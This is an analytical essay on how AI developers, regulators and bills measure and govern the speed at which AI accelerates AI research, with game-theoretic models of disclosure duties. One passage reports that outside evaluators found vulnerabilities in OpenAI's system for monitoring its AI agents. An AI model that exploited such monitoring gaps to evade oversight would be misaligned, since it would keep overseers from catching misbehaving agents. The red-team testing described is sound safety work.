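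On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met the policy's conditions. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report. She compared METR's public findings with the wording of the policy. Both conditions seemed to her to be satisfied, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason it remained so fast.

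Cotra's conclusion is compatible with METR's more cautious view of the August report, because METR was judging whether Anthropic had reached the trigger by 15 July, while Cotra used evidence up to October. Her conclusion is still less certain than it looks. METR thought the factor could easily be nearer 1.3, and the reference period may not be the fastest extended stretch that the policy requires. But that period already included some AI help, so the factor would be higher if measured against research without AI.

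Cotra also worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. In the policy's example, effective scale must grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, training methods have to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold, which is three years of normal improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times the normal rate. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better methods. With computing power fixed, the rate of improvement then rises with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that the figure is now about 10.

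Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for her own calculation. The match is only weak evidence that progress has doubled. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people have overestimated their own speedup before. Cotra's calculation also assumes the doubling, so it can show that the doubling is consistent with what staff report but can't confirm that it happened.

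On 10 November, in the third version of the prospectus, Anthropic formally stated that it had met the trigger. It based this on the overall pace of its progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had seen in the models it already had. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be right, as Zinner explains, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

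This is hard to reconcile with avoiding measurement. Anthropic had good reason to wait, since METR's main benchmark estimate of 1.9 was below 2 and had a wide interval. Instead, it acted on what it expected and accepted the duties before the evidence forced it to. This also addressed a weakness of benchmark trends, which show that research has sped up only after the resulting models exist.

Anthropic may instead have made the statement out of self-interest. A company that sells shares can be sued for omitting important facts from its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the statement more than its safety staff did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company was also asking governments to require its competitors to match its safety commitments, and evidence of strong self-acceleration helped its case. These motives don't make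 the statement false, but Anthropic might behave differently if it had less to gain from reporting a high figure.

Outsiders also can't check the determination. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A trigger based on private forecasts gives earlier warning than one based on measurements, but it gives the developer more control over when the warning comes.

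### OpenAI's figures and trigger

OpenAI has also published a good deal about its agents. It reported that their unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled since March, but that they still fail at most complex coding tasks for running finished models. A company trying to look slow would be unlikely to publish the improvement, and one trying only to impress investors would have little reason to mention the failures.

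These figures do not directly show whether OpenAI is near its own trigger. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI reaches the upper level if it has a model that amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

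OpenAI's upper level is as definite as Anthropic's trigger but requires a much larger speedup. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's factor of 2 would mean 10 weeks and OpenAI's factor of 5 would mean 4. The lower level would be reached sooner but is harder to test, because nobody can easily measure how much an imaginary assistant would have helped. A developer could argue in good faith for a long time about whether it had reached that level.

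The gap between the companies' triggers also matters for coordination. On the θ scale, Anthropic's trigger is at 0.5 and OpenAI's upper trigger is at 2, though this comparison is rough because the reference periods differ. Even if both companies measured perfectly and followed their policies exactly, one could declare an emergency while the other was far from its own trigger.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has let outsiders examine its internal use of AI and has accepted unwelcome findings. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. The exercise tested whether OpenAI could catch misbehaving agents, so it does not show how much faster the company's research is going.

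### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran to assess the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is further evidence that developers can be fairly open about misbehaving agents, although the pilot was not designed to estimate acceleration factors. xAI and Chinese companies did not take part, but the list of participants does not show whether any company refused.

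The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a trigger that resembles Anthropic's. It applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but the framework gives no number for "substantially". A second trigger applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI. A developer might leave the first trigger vague to avoid reaching it, or because it thought the measurements were too poor to justify a number. The dispute over 1.97 shows why a developer might think the measurements were too poor.

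Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but set no trigger for AI speeding up AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Developers revise these documents often, and a company may measure the speedup even without a formal trigger for it, because its chief executive needs to know whether spending on AI tools is paying off.

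In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China, tested models for seven kinds of risk, including uncontrolled AI research. The tests measure what a model can do on set tasks, but not how much faster a company such as DeepSeek improves its models by using them in its research.

Outsiders can run similar tests on any public model, which gives them some evidence about companies that publish nothing. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. In Anthropic's case, the internal models changed the result, so public tests could miss an acceleration at a company that did not release its best models.

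A company that publishes no acceleration factor may have an excellent estimate and want to keep it secret, or it may not have measured at all, because it is a free-rider, a sceptic or a case of coordinated ignorance. Anthropic and OpenAI have measured theirs, which should prompt only the companies in coordinated ignorance to start. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies unless the company tells them, either by choice or because someone requires it to.

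## What a duty to measure would change

A government that wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research could require a developer to measure its acceleration factor, report the result to a regulator, publish it, or slow down when the factor is high. A law can impose any of these four duties without the others, and each affects the slowing threshold differently. The examples below are again illustrations, with c = 0.5.

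### Measuring in private

A duty to measure would help most if developers were in coordinated ignorance. In the worked example, measuring costs 0.11, and developers measure only if they expect at least 46 percent of the industry to measure. If a law covers 40 percent of the industry, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.8, but measuring is worth only 0.106 to the other developers, less than it costs, so they still don't measure. If the law covers 60 percent, the value rises to 0.121, the rest of the industry starts to measure voluntarily, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Developers would then keep measuring even if the government repealed the law, because a measurement is worth 0.154 when every rival measures.

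This works only if developers believe their rivals comply. If a third of the covered developers file empty reports and everyone knows it, only 40 percent of the industry is informed, and the others stop measuring again.

Frontier developers already have some evidence, so a law would more often improve their evidence than create it. Suppose each has evidence as good as METR's assessment of Anthropic, and they share a belief centred on a factor of 1.9, with a standard deviation of a third on the θ scale. A law that required each to do twice as much work on measurement would lower the threshold from 0.66 to 0.60 and raise the chance of a successful slowdown from 26 to 32 percent. As before, the effect reverses if the shared belief is centred above 2 and disappears if they share no belief.

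### Reporting to a regulator

Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report, but it can still move the threshold by changing how outsiders behave. In the baseline, outsiders put more pressure on holdouts as self-acceleration rises, which they can do only if they know how strong it is.

Suppose that, without reports, outside pressure depends half on the true state θ and half on a fixed guess of 0.3, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6. A slowdown then needs a share 1 − (0.5θ + 0.15) of developers. With no shared belief among developers, the chance of success at the threshold θ* is one minus this share, and it must equal c. If c is 0.5, then 0.5θ* + 0.15 = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.7. If reports make outside pressure equal θ, the threshold falls to 0.5. But if outsiders had guessed 0.7, the threshold without reports would be 0.3, and accurate reports would raise it to 0.5.

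A report makes slowing down easier if outsiders had underestimated self-acceleration and harder if they had overestimated it. If the regulator does not act on the report, the threshold does not change.

### Publishing the result

Each developer can also use a published figure to judge what its rivals know. Suppose developers have private evidence as good as METR's, no earlier shared belief, and a published figure of the same quality. The threshold then falls almost to 0 if the published factor is 2.5, and rises almost to 1 if it is 1.5. At 1.9, as in the earlier example, either outcome is possible.

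Publishing company figures separately doesn't avoid this problem, since anyone can average them. If five developers each publish an estimate as good as METR's, and half the variance of their errors is common to all five, the average has a precision of about 35. That is well above 11.5, which is roughly the most precise public information can be while still guaranteeing a single equilibrium when private precision is 21. A regulator could stay under the limit by publishing only a broad range, but governments and customers would then also learn less.

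Publication can also reduce private measurement. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, Ui (2022) studies players who receive a free public signal and then buy private information at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy. As in Hellwig and Veldkamp's model, each player wants its action to be close to a target that depends on the state and on the average action of the others.

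Players buy information until their remaining uncertainty about the target falls to a level set by the price. If they don't care what others do, the target depends only on the state, so each extra unit of public precision replaces exactly one unit of private precision. If they want to match each other, it replaces more than one unit. When others rely more on the public signal, their actions respond less to anything the signal leaves out. This makes the target easier to predict, so a player needs to know less about the state.

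Suppose the state and the average action have equal weight in the target, and information is priced so that players with a public precision of 9 buy a private precision of 21. Solving Ui's model then gives these values:

| Public precision | Private precision that players buy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |

More public evidence leaves players knowing less until they stop buying private evidence altogether. After that, total precision rises with public precision, but it returns to 42 only when public precision alone reaches 42. Losing private evidence also makes multiple equilibria more likely. In the baseline model, a public precision of 12 allows a single threshold if private precision stays at 38, but not if private precision falls to 7.

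In Ui's model, publishing nothing is never the best policy, partly because public information saves players the cost of buying their own. In the investment game he considers, complete disclosure is always best, but an increase that falls short of it can do harm. Nobody can disclose θ exactly, so that risk remains here.

Ui's players also choose from a continuous range of actions, whereas developers in the baseline either slow or continue. In Szkup and Trevino's threshold model, a rough first public estimate can make private evidence more valuable. Developers also need some private evidence to run their own research. A government worried that publication would crowd out private measurement could require both, which would keep evidence from falling below a minimum but give up the savings Ui describes.

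### When a duty to disclose deters testing

A duty to disclose results applies only to results that exist. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that sellers who would have tested their own products voluntarily may choose not to if the law makes them disclose what they find.

Suppose a test is equally likely to show that a company's self-acceleration is safely under control or that it isn't. Investors would value part of the company's business at 10 after a good result, 0 after a bad one, and 5 if they knew nothing. The test costs 1, and investors can't see whether the company has run it.

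Without a disclosure rule, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Even if investors assumed that silent companies hadn't tested, they would value a company that tested at 10 half the time and 5 the other half. That averages 7.5, or 6.5 after paying for the test, which is more than the 5 it would be worth without testing, so every company tests. Investors work this out and treat silence as a bad result, so they learn every company's result.

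Suppose that any company that tests must disclose the result. Hiding a result would be illegal, so investors can believe a company that says it hasn't tested, and they value it at 5. A company that tests is worth 5 on average, minus the test's cost of 1. So no company tests, and investors learn nothing. The companies are better off than before because they save that cost.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell similarly concluded in 2012 that compulsory disclosure of product risks is better for customers once a firm has information, but that firms gather more of it when they are free to stay silent. Shavell had pointed out in 1994 that less testing isn't always a loss, since some tests help a seller get a better price without helping anyone make a better decision. A test that helped AI developers decide when to slow down would be more useful than those.

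The deterrent disappears if the company gains more than 1 from using the result itself. It also depends on enforcement, because if companies can test secretly and lie about it, investors have no reason to believe those that say they haven't tested. The deterrent gets stronger if outsiders punish bad news more than they reward good news, and the company may then refuse even a free test.

The deterrent also depends on the liability rule. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it remains if firms pay only for harm they cause through negligence. It disappears under strict liability, when firms pay for all harm they cause, because they then have nothing to gain by hiding a risk. Dario Amodei favours negligence liability for AI companies, which in this model would leave the deterrent in place. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants them to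 pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care".

In June 2025, METR proposed that developers share more about their training methods and internal models. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR acknowledged that disclosure might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. The direct remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Someone must then decide which tests count, and a developer that would rather not know the results has an incentive to run the least informative test allowed.

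### Acting on the result

Suppose the law makes a share L of the industry slow down, and the rest decide for themselves. At the threshold, a share 1 − c of the remaining developers slow down voluntarily, as in the baseline. The total must equal the share that a slowdown needs:

L + (1 − L)(1 − c) = 1 − θ*

so θ* = c(1 − L). If the law covers 40 percent of the industry, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3. When θ is below 0.3, however, the slowdown still fails and each covered developer loses 0.5. If those outside the law would gain a lot by holding out, none of them will join, and the law has to cover the whole required share by itself. This could easily happen if an American law didn't bind Chinese developers.

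The duty could also depend on the result. Suppose every developer must slow if its own measurement puts the acceleration factor above 1.5, and each measurement is as good as METR's. Enough developers then slow once the true factor reaches about 1.7, regardless of what they expect each other to do. But this kind of duty gives developers the most reason to avoid measuring or to choose methods that give low results. If every developer lowers its estimate by 0.2, enough of them slow only once the true factor reaches about 1.8.

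| Duty | Situation | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Nobody was measuring, and the law covers 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Measure | Complacent developers double their work | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Measure | Alarmed developers double their work | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Measure | No shared belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Report | Outsiders had guessed too low | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Report | Outsiders had guessed too high | 0.30 | 0.50 |
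| Publish | Published factor of 2.5 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |
| Publish | Published factor of 1.9 | 0.50 | Almost 0 or almost 1 |
| Publish | Published factor of 1.5 | 0.50 | Almost 1 |
| Slow down | The law covers 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A lower threshold isn't always better in practice. The model counts every successful slowdown as a benefit, so it leaves out the medicines and other products that an unnecessary slowdown might delay.

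### What current laws and bills require

Most of the rules on this subject concern reporting. The one aimed most directly at self-acceleration is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180), which Representatives George Whitesides (D) and Pat Harrigan (R) introduced in August 2026. Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes the bill as a response to "Pacing the Frontier" and argues that the government has no reliable way to track how fast AI companies' internal capabilities are accelerating.

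The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add conditions to the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models before release. NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop the model. The information to be disclosed includes any metric the company keeps "in the ordinary course of business" and an estimate of how much work AI did without human review. NIST would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself.

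Signing an agreement would remain voluntary, so a developer that disliked the questions could decline to have its model tested. One that took part could stop keeping the relevant metrics, and the bill doesn't clearly require a company to produce an estimate if it has none. The bill's duty is therefore close to the one that deters testing in the sellers' example, although NIST's own test would at least provide some evidence even if the developer chose to stay ignorant. That evidence would show what the model can do, but not how much faster the company's research is going.

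The bill also refers only to agreements that NIST enters into, so it seems not to affect existing ones. The government signed several in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is broader. According to a report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the bill would require developers to publish a framework explaining how they use risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one used only inside a company, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. None of these provisions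 depends on an acceleration factor, so a company's research could double in speed without triggering a report.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer. It would require reports on internal models that have shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, but only "when unprompted". Most of the acceleration that METR and Anthropic have tried to measure comes from agents carrying out researchers' requests. Read literally, the bill would not require a developer to report a model that did a year's research in a month at the developer's request.

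All three are still bills, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use, and to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use. IFP finds that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which could make it harder for a company to hide a result its staff consider dangerous.

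The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess the risks of their most capable models and report to the EU's AI Office, but they publish only limited summaries. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider, so signers have some duty to test for it. Like NIST's proposed evaluation, though, the test covers what the model can do, not how fast the company's own research is moving.

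The White House has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed its accord on "super intelligence" in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A month before the accord, the White House decided to share its framework for reviewing new models only with participating companies, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes. The public therefore can't tell whether reviewers ask how much AI speeds up developers' own research.

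### Proposals to go further

In March 2025, METR's *AI Action Plan comment* recommended that the US government itself measure how far leading developers had automated their research. The government would then not have to rely on metrics the companies chose, but it would need staff who could do the work.

IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, and had earlier suggested a staff of 184. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies. METR used about two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic, so the same level of scrutiny at five companies all year would take 12 or 13 people. The budget would cover that, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for people who can do this work.

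IFP is more cautious about publication. It wants companies to share a long list of figures, including how quickly their models improve, how often people review AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it advises against a legal duty to disclose these figures and would limit compulsory publication to information about risk management, incidents and similar matters. This avoids punishing companies for measuring. It also lets them keep their acceleration factors secret.

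Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has already started to work with such evaluators. Amodei would also let the government block a model's training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.

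Embedded evaluators could satisfy both the duty to measure and the duty to report. They would see the evidence a company left out of its own reports, though they might not be able to publish it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. It argues that AI safety would be far easier to govern if companies published all their research.

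Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If Congress passed it unchanged, California probably could not fill the gap by requiring developers to report how much AI speeds up their own research.

### A waiting period that needs no acceleration factor

Amodei's most novel proposal would require a company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. The proposal does not use the acceleration factor.

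A fixed wait gives a developer no reason to avoid measuring, because a high acceleration factor doesn't make the wait longer. The wait also becomes more restrictive as self-acceleration grows faster, even if nobody has measured the acceleration. A company that waits 60 days does its research with models 60 days behind its best. The wait reduces the acceleration factor by 11 percent if the factor doubles every year, and by 37 percent if it doubles every three months.

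| Time in which the acceleration factor doubles | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −3% | −11% | −16% |
| 6 months | −5% | −20% | −29% |
| 3 months | −10% | −37% | −50% |

These figures are calculated as if models improve continuously, and they leave out the further effect of slower research on later models. Forecasters who included such effects found modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, and found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The delay is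 limited because research continues with the best model the company has already deployed. The two results are not independent, since both rely on the group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, which gives a delay of 84 days, and finds even that hopelessly short. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), competitive pressure explains why the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei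 has called even a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that would wait 90 days if the law bound its rivals, but only 14 on its own, is behaving much as the baseline model predicts.

The proposal still requires some measurement, because someone must decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose this means a gain of 5 points on a capability index. A company could deploy five models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Minor updates would then sometimes have to wait, and companies would have a reason to score low on the index.

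An agency that can extend the wait also needs a basis for doing so. The acceleration factor is an obvious candidate, but if a high factor leads to a longer wait, developers again have a reason not to measure it. A fixed schedule avoids this problem but can't respond to new evidence. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes an older idea, in which each company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models and promise not to go faster unless a less cautious rival was about to overtake it. That limit can fit the danger much better than a fixed schedule, but it relies on the company to measure its own pace honestly.

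### Complying without informing anyone

A developer can obey a reporting duty and still reveal very little, most easily by choosing a convenient metric. Suppose the true acceleration factor is 2, and a company has five ways to estimate it, each with an independent error as large as METR's. If the company always reports the lowest estimate, it will report about 1.5 on average. Real measures disagree enough to make this possible. IFP notes that in August 2026 Anthropic's benchmarks suggested its latest models had moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup.

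A regulator could choose the metric in advance and require results for every model, including unreleased ones. But companies would train their models for the chosen benchmark, and the metric might soon be out of date. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. Measuring self-acceleration involves much the same problems. A better rule for now might require companies to report every estimate they make, with the method behind each. That would make selective reporting harder, but it would also give companies a reason to make fewer estimates, unless the law sets a minimum.

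A developer could also avoid a meaningful measurement by surveying only a few staff. If all 16 people in a survey answer no to a question, as many as 17 percent of the whole staff might plausibly still answer yes. If 130 people all answer no, that figure falls to about 2 percent. But a larger sample doesn't correct people's tendency to misjudge how much AI helps them. Evaluators could check a random sample of the claims against records of how long similar work took before, though this would take staff time and intrude somewhat on employees' work. Many research tasks would also have no earlier equivalent.

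Narrow definitions are harder to fix, because a broad one covers much ordinary work. If the AI Incident Reporting Act dropped the word "unprompted", it might cover every coding assistant. One alternative is to regulate something that auditors can count. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety and that auditors check the split. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so the auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research. Publication would expose a company that used the share to improve capabilities, and rivals could copy whatever it found. The drawback is that companies could no longer keep useful safety work to themselves, and some safety work also makes models more capable.

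Finally, heavy redaction can leave outsiders with a conclusion they can't check. In 2025, METR proposed different levels of disclosure, so that governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries could see what the public can't. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked partly like this, except that the company decided what to redact. A regulator could make that decision instead and require the company to justify each redaction, though the public would still have to trust someone else's judgement. Reviews would also take longer, the regulator would need experts who understood the material, and its files would become a target for spies.

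### Would disclosure help rivals go faster?

Companies' strongest objection is that explaining why research has sped up helps others speed up too. IFP considers this concern manageable. It argues that most leading companies in America and China already understand the general science, and that the public interest in knowing how fast each company is automating its research outweighs commercial secrecy. It would make an exception for some recent breakthroughs.

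The argument is convincing for a headline figure but weaker for other items on IFP's list, such as how each company divides its computing power and how much each source of progress has contributed. A rival could use those figures to decide where to invest. If every developer published these figures, perhaps none would gain much on the others, but all could make faster progress, which would increase the danger the figures were supposed to reveal.

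Reporting these details only to the government would keep them from rivals, unless someone stole them. Publishing them after a delay would make them less useful to competitors, but also to everyone else. If a company were progressing at double the normal pace, it would make a year's worth of ordinary progress during a six-month delay, and the public would only learn where it had been before that.
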